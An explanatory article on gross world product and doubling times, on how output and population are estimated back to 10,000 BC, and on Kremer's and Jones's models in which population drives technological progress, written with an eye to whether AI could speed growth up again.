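# Extrapolating technological progress from gross world product and its doubling times

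## Gross world product, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists have estimated it back to the beginnings of farming, with less confidence the further back they go. By their estimates, GWP once took many centuries to double and now doubles in about twenty years. Some forecasters treat the shorter doubling time as evidence that technological progress has sped up, and they extrapolate the trend to ask whether progress will speed up again, perhaps through artificial intelligence (AI).

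### What GWP counts

GWP is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026), whose world series runs from the year 1 to 2025, defines GDP as the total value added from producing goods and services in a country or region each year. A producer's value added is its sales revenue minus what it paid other firms for materials. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4, the sales total $7. That total counts the wheat three times, so GDP instead includes only the value added, which is $1 + $1 + $2 = $4, the price of the bread.

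Prices change from year to year, so the money value of output can rise even when the amount produced does not. Statisticians therefore revalue each year's output at the prices of one fixed year and call the result real output. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), a lending organisation of 191 countries, expects real world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026 while consumer prices rise by 4.7%, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). If all prices moved in step with consumer prices, the uncorrected total would grow by almost 8%, wrongly suggesting that the world economy doubles every nine years.

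Prices also differ between places. A haircut that costs $30 in New York might cost the equivalent of $5 in Delhi at the market exchange rate, so a sum at market rates would count the Delhi haircut as one sixth of the New York one. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this. A PPP rate is the amount of local currency that buys what one US dollar would buy in the United States, so two equal haircuts count equally. Statisticians who make both corrections state their results in international dollars, a hypothetical currency. One 2021 international dollar, as Our World in Data explains, is worth what one US dollar would have bought in the United States in 2021. Other series use other base years, and 1990 is common in long-run work. Totals in 1990 dollars and totals in 2021 dollars are not directly comparable. Growth rates are much more comparable, but they can still differ because each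 set of PPP rates gives countries slightly different weights.

GWP can also rise without anyone getting richer. If the world's population doubles and output per person stays the same, GWP doubles. Exactly, (1 + growth of total output) = (1 + growth of population) × (1 + growth of output per person), so population growth of 1% and per-person growth of 2% make total growth of 3.02%. The mix of population growth and per-person growth has changed a great deal over history. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy, points out that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so earlier GWP growth was mostly population growth. In the last century or so, families in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen for many.

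Forecasters who work with the long record mostly use total output. Roodman preferred it to population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity for innovation. However, a reader cannot tell from a doubling of GWP alone whether people learned to make better things or more people were making the same things.

### Growth rates and doubling times

If output grows by a fraction *g* every year, then after *T* years it stands at (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting level. The doubling time is the *T* at which that multiple reaches 2. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2 gives

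*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a rate of 3% enters as 0.03.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after a century, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.1 |
| 3% | 23 years | 19 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion |
| 100% | 1 year | more than 10^30 |

For small growth rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. At 3% this gives 23 years, the same as the formula. At 30% it gives 2.3 years, which is too short, and at 100% it gives 0.7 years, when the true doubling time is one year.

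The annual growth rate *g* can also be calculated from the doubling time *T*, as *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1. This helps with historical data, where often only the levels of output at two dates are known. In the series Roodman uses, world output in 2019 was about $74 trillion in 1990 PPP dollars, twice its level in 2000. Doubling in 19 years corresponds to growth of 3.7% a year.

That figure describes a doubling that has already happened, whereas a doubling time calculated from a single year's growth holds only if growth stays at that rate for decades. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported in October that the IMF put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, which give doubling times of 20 and 23 years. Business Standard reported an IMF forecast of 3.4% for 2027, which gives 21 years.

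Different institutions also report different growth rates. World Bank (2026) figures, published in June, put world growth at 2.9% in 2025, 2.5% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. The gap between these and the IMF's figures probably comes from the weight each country gets in the average. The timing of the forecasts can explain little of it, because the two institutions differ by more than half a percentage point even for 2025, which was already over. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has one overview table for its main forecast and another at market-exchange-rate weights. The choice of weights matters because countries grow at very different rates. The IMF expects growth of 7.0% in India this year and 1.1% in the euro area. With equal weights, their combined growth is about 4%. If India gets a quarter of the weight, as it might under a method that values its cheap services at market rates,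 combined growth is 2.6%. For 2025, the IMF's figure implies a doubling time of 20 years and the World Bank's implies 24, a difference that need not have anything to do with technology.

Most year-to-year changes in growth don't reflect changes in technology either. The World Bank attributes the 2026 slowdown to the conflict in the Middle East and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. It warns that a worse disruption of energy supplies, together with substantial financial stress, could cut growth to 1.3%. The doubling time based on that year alone would be 54 years, more than twice the figure for 2025, even though no technology would have been lost. Averages over longer periods are safer to use. The World Bank's 2027 forecast is 0.4 percentage points below the average for the 2010s, which makes that average 3.2% and the doubling time 22 years.

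### Exponential and superexponential growth

In mathematics, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. The rate can be low, even though "exponential" means very fast in everyday speech. An economy that grows by 0.1% every year is growing exponentially, and so is a virus whose carriers double in number every week. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

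Two hypothetical economies start at the same size, and both take 20 years to double for the first time. One continues to double every 20 years, while each doubling in the other takes half as long as the one before.

| Output | Exponential economy reaches it in | Superexponential economy reaches it in | Growth rate of the superexponential economy on the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 0 | year 0 | – |
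| 2 | year 20 | year 20 | 3.5% |
| 4 | year 40 | year 30 | 7.2% |
| 8 | year 60 | year 35 | 14.9% |

The two economies are indistinguishable in size for the first 20 years, but 15 years later the superexponential one is more than twice as large as the other. Doublings in the superexponential column take 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, and their sum never passes 40 years. On paper, output becomes infinite in year 40, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Only some superexponential curves have one. If a growth rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, growth is superexponential for as long as that continues, yet output is finite at every date. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on how fast the growth rate climbs as the economy gets bigger, and much of the dispute over fitted curves is about that.

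On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth appears as a straight line and superexponential growth bends upward. Roodman plotted gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 on such a chart and added the best-fitting straight line to show how badly it matches the data.

World output in his series rises from $1.6 billion to $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. That is about fifteen and a half doublings in roughly 12,000 years. Had growth been exponential, each doubling would have taken nearly 780 years. Instead, doublings took more than 1,300 years on average before 1820 and 30 years on average after it, and the one that ended in 2019 took 19. The oldest figures are educated guesses, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to account for a difference that large.

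### The argument from doubling times

People who forecast from this record assume that a society's output reflects what its people know how to make. World output once took a millennium or more to double and now doubles in decades, so they infer that this knowledge is growing faster than it used to. A larger economy can also put more people and resources into finding new ideas, which may lead to the next doubling sooner. Because growth has already sped up so much, they think it could speed up again.

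Gross world product is an imperfect measure of technological progress, because output also grows when people work more or accumulate more machines. Economists use total factor productivity to measure the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Extrapolating from past growth to future growth is even less certain, because the recent record doesn't fit the earlier pattern. Roodman fitted a model to the history of output and found that growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than the model would predict from earlier data. He notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether this one is different.

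In its modest form, the argument supports only the claim that nobody should be confident of another century of 3% growth. Roodman reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, so the future could hold an economic explosion, a collapse or some mixture of the two, and he claims no great insight into which. A more ambitious forecaster would extend the curve to the year in which growth becomes enormous and use that year as the predicted date for some technology. That requires the curve to have the right shape, the slowdown to be temporary, and the technology in question to be what drives output.

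The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues (1960) began this line of work. The economists Michael Kremer (1993), J. Bradford DeLong (1998) and Robin Hanson (2000) continued it, as did Roodman (2020).

The method appeals largely because it offers an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. A homeowner planning a kitchen renovation takes an inside view by adding up the time for each task, and an outside view by asking neighbours how long theirs took. The neighbours' figures will often be closer because they include delays that nobody plans for. Forecasts of AI are open to similar errors because they tend to rest on opinions about particular systems and research programmes, and the experts disagree. Extrapolating from the output record doesn't require such opinions. The record measures the economic effects of the plough, the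 printing press and the computer chip in the same terms, and it covers a period in which the pace of change itself changed greatly, a possibility that a forecaster with only a few decades of data might overlook.

The IMF's staff base their forecasts on present circumstances such as oil prices, shipping routes and investment in data centres. In their scenario of faster AI adoption, world GDP could be a further 0.6% higher by 2029, Business Standard reported. By contrast, forecasters who extrapolate from the long-run record seriously consider growth of 30% a year, a rate that would add 0.6% in a little over a week.

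The quality of an outside view depends on which past cases it uses, and for world output that choice is unusually hard. A forecaster who uses the decades since 1990 will predict continued growth of around 3% a year, while one who uses the whole 12,000 years will predict acceleration. There is only one history of world output to draw on, and most of its fifteen or so doublings happened before anyone measured output.

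## How world output is estimated back to 10,000 BC

For dates before modern statistics, economists estimate world output by multiplying population by average income. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper that accompanies his essay, Roodman (2020) uses a population of 4 million and an average income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC, which gives a world output of $1.6 billion. All dollar figures in this section are in 1990 international dollars.

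No single source covers the whole period, so he joined several:

| Period | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10,000 BC | Deevey (1960) | $400, by assumption |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | McEvedy and Jones (1978) | Interpolation from $400 to $467 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | McEvedy and Jones up to 1400 | Maddison for 1, 1000 and 1500, interpolation between them |
| 1500 to 2010 | Maddison (2010) | Maddison (2010) |
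| After 2010 | United Nations | IMF growth rates |

Almost every long series of world output relies on the work of Angus Maddison, an economist who spent much of his career reconstructing historical incomes. Our World in Data uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards. It extends them back to 1820 using growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues his work, and then back to the year 1 using growth rates from Maddison's own last database. For example, if the Maddison Project estimates that output in 1950 was a fifth of its 1990 level, then the 1950 figure in the joined series is a fifth of the World Bank's figure for 1990. Using growth rates avoids the problem that the three sources use different prices.

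### Counting people before censuses

For deep prehistory, the usual source is Edward Deevey's 1960 article in *Scientific American*. Deevey multiplied a guess at population density by a guess at the inhabited area. For 300,000 BC he used 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres, which gives about a million people. Later estimates aren't clearly better. Robin Hanson preferred Kenneth Weiss's 1984 estimate of half a million people for a still earlier period, but Roodman redid Weiss's multiplication, got 9.65 million, and kept Deevey's numbers.

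For population estimates from 10,000 BC until modern censuses, most researchers use the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were frank about how little evidence they had: "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) tried to trace where their numbers came from.

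Where a country had an early census, McEvedy and Jones worked backwards from it. Historians can do this well if they have good records of births and deaths. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield used such records to estimate England's population from the 1841 census back to 1541, but few other places have them. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they report populations as far back as 400 BC. They also gave identical growth rates to countries they thought similar. Guinnane found that 35% of the countries in their atlas have the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

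McEvedy and Jones often estimated a region's population from the kind of economy it had and how many people it could feed. For the period before 10,000 BC, they relied partly on the density of present-day gorillas, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023), a survey of the available datasets. Inferring population from the economy may be sensible when nothing else is available, but it causes trouble for anyone who later uses the population figures to study the economy. Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit organisation, that such a researcher only gets back the assumption McEvedy and Jones started with.

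They estimated world population in the year 1 at 170 million, and defended the figure partly by saying that it fitted the exponentially rising curve they believed everyone agreed on. Other published estimates for that year run as high as 330 million. If the true number was 265 million, which is their estimate for the year 1000, world population did not grow over the first millennium.

Joins between sources also need care. Deevey estimates 3.34 million people in 25,000 BC, and McEvedy and Jones estimate 4 million in 10,000 BC, which together imply a doubling time of 58,000 years. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined the same sources but calculated growth across this gap from Deevey's figures alone. His rate of 0.0031% a year implies a doubling time of 22,000 years.

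### Why agreement between the series means little

The published population series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. J. Bradford De Long, who made the first estimates of world output going back a million years, thought they were so close that it hardly mattered which he used, but he wrote in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) that their agreement didn't make them correct.

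The estimates are close mainly because researchers copied each other's figures. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, who took them from Deevey, from McEvedy and Jones, and, for the twentieth century, from the United Nations. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) used Kremer's figures for another model of long-run growth. Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, and by Guinnane's count he changed only 23% of their figures for the year 1000. McEvedy and Jones had relied on estimates that were decades old. Fitting the same curve to Kremer's series and then to De Long's therefore does not test it on two independent records.

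The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which many climate researchers use, also draws largely on McEvedy and Jones and on Maddison. Newberry prefers it to the other population datasets for the period since 5000 BC and calls it essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones apart from more reliable recent figures and some regional additions. However, its early figures differ greatly from those in Kremer's series. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017), which documents HYDE, gives a population of 19 million in 5000 BC, while Kremer's series gives 5 million. The implied population doubling time between 10,000 and 5000 BC is more than 15,000 years on Kremer's figures and about 2,400 years on HYDE's.

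### Income before 1820

Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and for many later dates. Some of the early figures are close to assumptions. De Long reports that, for the three centuries before 1820, Maddison preferred to assume no growth in Asia and Africa, growth of 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and 0.2% in Western Europe.

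To get from the year 1 back to 10,000 BC, Roodman set income in 10,000 BC and earlier at $400, Maddison's estimate of subsistence. He then assumed that between any two dates with an income figure, the logarithm of income moves in proportion to the logarithm of population. If *P* is population and *y* is income per person, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the two dates, then

ln *y* = ln *y*₀ + (ln *y*₁ − ln *y*₀) × (ln *P* − ln *P*₀) / (ln *P*₁ − ln *P*₀)

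For example, the series has 50 million people in 1000 BC. On a logarithmic scale, that is 68% of the way from 4 million to Roodman's 168 million for the year 1, so income must be 68% of the way from $400 to $467, or $444.

Income in this stretch depends only on population, so output does too, and equals a constant times population to the power 1.04. Between 10,000 BC and the year 1, population rises 42-fold and output 49-fold, so population growth accounts for 96% of the growth in output, measured in logarithms. The other 4% comes from income per person, which rises from an assumed $400 to an estimated $467. In the same series, population accounts for only 45% of the growth between 1820 and 1950. The early part of a chart of world output over the last 12,000 years therefore reflects mostly guesses about population, while the recent part reflects mostly economic statistics.

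Roodman admits his interpolation can get short periods wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people were left to share the land. But his series has average world income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, because population fell.

De Long had instead estimated early incomes from population growth. If people who have more to eat have more children, and more of those children survive, then population should grow faster when income is further above subsistence. He compared population growth with Maddison's income figures from 1820 to about the Second World War and found a close relationship. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth corresponded to $1,165 more income per person. He then applied this relationship to earlier periods.

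His tables imply an income of about $340 when population isn't growing, plus $1,165 for each percentage point of annual population growth. Around the year 1, population was growing by 0.055% a year on his smoothed measure, which adds $64 and makes income $404. Around the year 1000, growth was 0.132%, which adds $154 and makes income $494.

Maddison later published estimates that conflict with De Long's. They show world income per person falling from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in the year 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500, whereas De Long's rise only to $512 by 1500. Roodman counts this against De Long's method, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Maddison was also estimating incomes that nobody had measured.

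Roodman's more basic objection is that De Long took the relationship from the wrong period. In a Malthusian economy, extra output goes to feeding extra people, so a rise in income doesn't last. After 1820, incomes kept rising while population grew. A slope that describes the escape from Malthusian conditions may be a poor guide to the thousands of years spent under them. Roodman also found problems in the calculation. Some of the data behind the slope were interpolated, and De Long's smoothed growth rate for the year 1 weights three intervals equally, although one lasts 13 years and the others nearly 200 or more.

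The case for low early incomes doesn't depend on De Long's slope. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014), a reprint with new passages, he pointed out that a preindustrial population with plenty of food can roughly double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. World population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so most people must have been close to subsistence. Skeletons support this, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today.

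The skeletons also cast doubt on both income series. Men just before the invention of agriculture were about as tall as men today, which suggests that they ate better than the farmers who came after them. Yet De Long and Roodman both estimate that income was slightly higher in the year 1 than in 10,000 BC. Correcting this would not change estimated long-run growth much. If income in 10,000 BC was $600 instead of $400, output still rose more than 30-fold by the year 1.

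### De Long's fourfold adjustment

De Long's preferred series also adjusts for new kinds of goods, because the economist William Nordhaus had argued that standard statistics miss much of their benefit. De Long estimated that about three quarters of world spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and he inferred from the remaining quarter that the range of goods has grown about fourfold. In some economic models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of different goods, so he multiplied the growth in income per person since 1800 by four.

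He kept income in 1990 the same in both versions and lowered the earlier figures. The adjustment reduces income in 1800 from $722, in what he calls the ex-Nordhaus series, to $195. Output between 1800 and 2000 then doubles every 25 years on average instead of every 34. Growth rates before 1800 hardly change, because every earlier figure falls by the same proportion.

De Long calls the size of his adjustment for new goods somewhat arbitrary, and Newberry prefers the series without it for that reason. Roodman objects to the starting date of 1800. Goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, so starting the adjustment in 1800 exaggerates the change in growth at that point. He could not measure the earlier improvement, so he left the adjustment out. Leaving it out seems safer for studying acceleration, even though new goods clearly matter to how well people live.

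### Doubling times and margins of error

De Long quotes rounded population figures from Kremer. They give, for example, an average population doubling time of 136 years from 1750 to 1850, calculated as 100 × ln 2 / ln(1,200/720).

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 0.04% | 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 1,560 years |
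| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 136 years |
| 1850 to 1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.74% | 94 years |
| 1950 to about 2000 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 1.8% | 40 years |

The doubling time shortens in every row, but this pattern depends partly on which dates are chosen. In Kremer's full table, population doubles from 50 to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BC, growing three times as fast as in the first millennium AD. It doesn't grow between 200 and 400 AD or between 1200 and 1300, and it falls over the next century.

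Output doubling times also depend on the income figures. Growth between the years 1 and 1000 implies a doubling time of about 1,070 years in De Long's ex-Nordhaus series and about 1,630 years in Roodman's, although the two series use almost the same population figures. By the second half of the twentieth century, rising incomes matter more than such differences between the series, and output in De Long's series doubles every 18 years while population doubles every 40.

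Roodman uses HYDE's error bands for the uncertainty in the population figures, but not its population estimates. The table shows the bands around HYDE's own figures.

| Date | Error band | HYDE's estimate (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | ±100% | 4.4 | under 0.01 to 8.9 |
| AD 1 | ±75% | 232 | 58 to 406 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 592 | 444 to 740 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 |
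| 2000 | ±1% | 6,113 | 6,052 to 6,174 |

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues based these bands partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and they don't say how likely the true population is to fall inside them. Even if it does, the early bands allow very different growth rates. Population doubled every 3,700 years if it grew from 8.9 million in 10,000 BC to 58 million in the year 1, but every 650 years if it grew from 10,000 to 406 million. For the twentieth century, the doubling time ranges only from 50 to 55 years. The bands cover population alone, so errors in income estimates add further uncertainty about output.

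When Roodman fits his model, he gives less weight to less certain observations. The weight is 1/(1 + 2*h*²), where *h* is the error band as a fraction, so a figure for 10,000 BC counts a third as much as a recent one. His reasoning for the formula assumes the errors at different dates are independent. They probably aren't, since McEvedy and Jones chose some of their figures to fit a curve. In his audit of these data, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examines how far such choices account for the apparent shape of growth.

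## Why growth could measure technology before 1800

Because income per person changed so little before 1800, the early output series is mostly a population series. Population can still indicate how technology advanced if technology determined how many people the world could feed. This is the case in a Malthusian economy, which Thomas Malthus described in 1798. It requires that land be scarce, so that each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and that families raise more surviving children when they are better off. A better plough then raises income per person only until the population grows enough to bring it back down.

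### From technology to population

Kremer writes the output of such an economy as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly output responds to extra labour. Land does not appear because its amount never changes. Dividing both sides by *L* gives income per person, *A* / *L*^(1−α), which rises with technology and falls with population. Income stays constant only if *L*^(1−α) grows as fast as *A*, so

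population growth = technology growth / (1 − α)

Kremer takes α to be about 2/3. If technology grows by 0.1% a year, population then grows by 0.3% a year. Output also grows by 0.3%, of which 0.1 percentage points come directly from better technology and 0.2 from the extra workers. A single invention that raises *A* by 10% first makes everyone 10% richer. Income returns to its old level once population has grown by a third (1.1³ = 1.33).

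The formula can also be used to estimate technological progress from population growth. If 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners in a competitive economy, is one third, the 42-fold rise in population between 10,000 BC and the year 1 implies that technology improved about 3.5-fold. The estimate depends heavily on that share. Kremer considers one third generous, because sharecroppers' landlords usually took less than half the crop and even very poor people do more than farm. If the share was one tenth, technology improved by only about 45%.

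Forecasters who argue from acceleration need to know only how much technological growth sped up, which is easier to measure than the growth rate itself. Population grew nearly five times as fast between 1500 and 1750 as in the first millennium. If land's share of output stayed the same, technology also grew nearly five times as fast, whatever that share was.

The measure works over centuries, not decades, because population takes generations to respond. It also fails when technology grows too fast. World population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, which with α = 2/3 offsets technology growth of only about 0.7% a year. Any faster technology growth makes people richer.

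### Did better technology leave people no richer?

Kremer assumed that better technology had raised population without changing income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If he was right, countries with more advanced technology should have been more densely populated but no richer per person.

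Comparing technology directly with population density could mislead, since denser populations might themselves encourage invention. Ashraf and Galor therefore measured technology indirectly, by how long ago the inhabitants of a country had taken up farming. Societies that farmed earlier also developed writing, metalworking and transport earlier. Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.1% more people per square kilometre in 1500, after allowing for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent.

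Something unobserved might still have caused both early farming and dense population, so they used only the differences in farming history that they could trace to the number of local wild plants and animals suitable for domestication. The estimated effect on density rose to 2.1% in the 96 countries with the necessary data.

Income figures exist for far fewer countries (26 to 31, depending on the year). Ashraf and Galor estimated both effects on these smaller samples.

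| Effect of a 1% longer farming history | Year 1 | Year 1000 | Year 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On population density | +1.01% | +0.83% | +1.34% |
| On income per person | +0.11% | +0.07% | +0.16% |

The density effects are statistically significant and the income effects are not, but with so few countries the margin of error is wide. For 1500, the estimates are compatible with an income effect of a little over 0.4%, almost a third of the effect on density. Most of the benefit of better technology went into larger populations, but some may have gone into higher incomes.

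A more awkward problem is that the income figures are Maddison's estimates. If he had made them by assuming that premodern people were all about equally poor, the test would confirm the theory automatically. Ashraf and Galor cite his statement that he did not. When they gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data, the effect for the year 1000 rose to 0.12% and became weakly significant, but it was still small. They also found that countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BC and the year 1 became more densely populated over the next thousand years, while their incomes hardly differed.

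### From population back to technology

If technology had improved at a constant rate, a Malthusian population would have grown exponentially. Kremer explains acceleration by also assuming that more people produce more ideas.

This follows from a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. If a farmer eats a bushel of wheat, nobody else can eat it, but a million farmers can rotate their crops in the same way at once. Working out how to rotate crops costs the same however many people later do it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. In the simplest version of the model,

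technology growth = *k* × *L*

where *k* is the average person's research productivity. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

population growth = *k* × *L* / (1 − α)

so the growth rate is proportional to the number of people. If 100 million people grow by 0.05% a year, 200 million grow by 0.1%, and each doubling takes about half as long as the previous one. This is hyperbolic growth, a kind of superexponential growth that has a finite-time singularity.

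The model does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it could make better use of technology from elsewhere. He also considers that poor people may invent less. A sudden rise in births would then add potential inventors but make each of them poorer. With α = 2/3, this would reduce total invention only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Over the long run, the effect of income on invention hardly matters, because a Malthusian population grows in response to better technology and income stays where it was.

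The economist Ester Boserup had proposed a different link, in which overcrowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer rejects it because incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. If Boserup were right, richer people should have felt less pressure to invent.

The simple version also assumes that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. A more general equation drops this assumption:

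technology growth = *k* × *L*^ψ × *A*^(φ−1)

Here ψ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they help each other. If φ is below 1, further percentage improvements get harder as technology advances. In a Malthusian economy, population growth is then proportional to *L*^*B*, where

*B* = ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

The exponent *B* is the scale effect. The simple model has ψ = φ = 1, so *B* = 1. If φ is 0, *B* falls to 2/3 and growth still accelerates. Steady exponential growth requires *B* to be exactly zero, which would be a coincidence. Roodman (2026), a later version of his technical paper, likewise concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

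If technology had accelerated without any contribution from population, ψ would be 0 and φ would have to be about 4 to match the historical record. Kremer points out that doubling *A* would then make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase eightfold.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer first checked whether the growth rate of world population had been proportional to its size. He divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the growth rate in each with the population at its start. Every additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as proportionality requires, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. It predicts 1.6% growth for the 1960s, when actual growth was 2.0%, and 2.3%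 for the 1980s, when growth had slowed to 1.8%.

He also estimated *B* directly and got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. He advised treating these estimates with caution because quite different values fit the data almost equally well.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because growth rates before 1500 are all tiny compared with those of the twentieth century, so the recent periods largely determine the fit. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the figure fell to 62%. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel (2020) objects that such regressions show only that growth increased at some point, which everyone already knew. A long period of slow exponential growth followed by a single jump around 1800 would also produce a positive slope.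 Roodman replied that this was too harsh, because Kremer had also checked whether the errors around his line looked random, and a badly wrong model should fail that check. Garfinkel said he had not meant to dismiss those checks. But in his own regression on data up to 1700, he could not distinguish *B* from zero.

Kremer's answer doesn't depend on recent data. In his figures, population grew by an average of less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. But the second increase depends on the uncertain estimate for the year 1. If 265 million people were alive then instead of 170 million, the last two rates become 0.042% and 0.045%, so growth barely accelerates between the two periods.

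Kremer's other test uses regions that had no contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, because they started with more inhabitants. Kremer compared the regions around 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas.

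| Region | Land area (thousand km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83,980 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38,430 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7,690 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and tools with handles, and had lost the skill of making bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had nothing to do with technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

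The model fits the sizes of the differences in population density less well. Kremer set research productivity to match the Old World's density, which required a value about six times as high as his regression suggests. The model then predicted 0.034 people per square kilometre in Australia, close to the estimate, but only 0.056 in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate there. Starting with 10 million people instead of 4 million, and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2.

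The Old World may also have pulled ahead because of its crops and animals rather than because it had more inventors. Large continents tend to have more wild species worth domesticating, and Ashraf and Galor treat the size and orientation of continents as reasons why some regions began farming early. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations, but the comparison is still valuable because it doesn't depend on small differences between ancient growth rates.

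### How much of the increase in ideas came from population?

Jones built a model of the same feedback and simulated the world economy from 25,000 BC onwards. People in his model choose how many children to have, death rates fall as consumption rises, and some of the workforce looks for new ideas. The number of ideas they find each year is proportional to

(number of researchers)^(3/4) × *A*^(1/2)

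so ψ is 3/4 and φ is 1/2. Doubling the number of researchers yields less than twice as many ideas, because some of them discover the same thing. The fraction of people who do research equals the fraction of output that society pays to inventors. Jones calls this fraction property rights, although it also covers prizes and royal patronage.

In the simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between the first period and the twentieth century. Jones splits this increase into three factors that multiply together.

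| Period | Population | Earlier knowledge | Rewards for invention | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 26.9 | 39 |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 19.1 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 267 |
| 1500 to 1900 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 38.8 | 3,834 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 108 | 4.2 | 245 | 110,467 |

Population rose almost 500-fold by 1900, which counts as a factor of about 108 after the model's adjustment for duplicated research. Earlier discoveries made new ones only about four times easier. Better rewards for invention contributed the largest factor, 245, and most of that increase came in the twentieth century.

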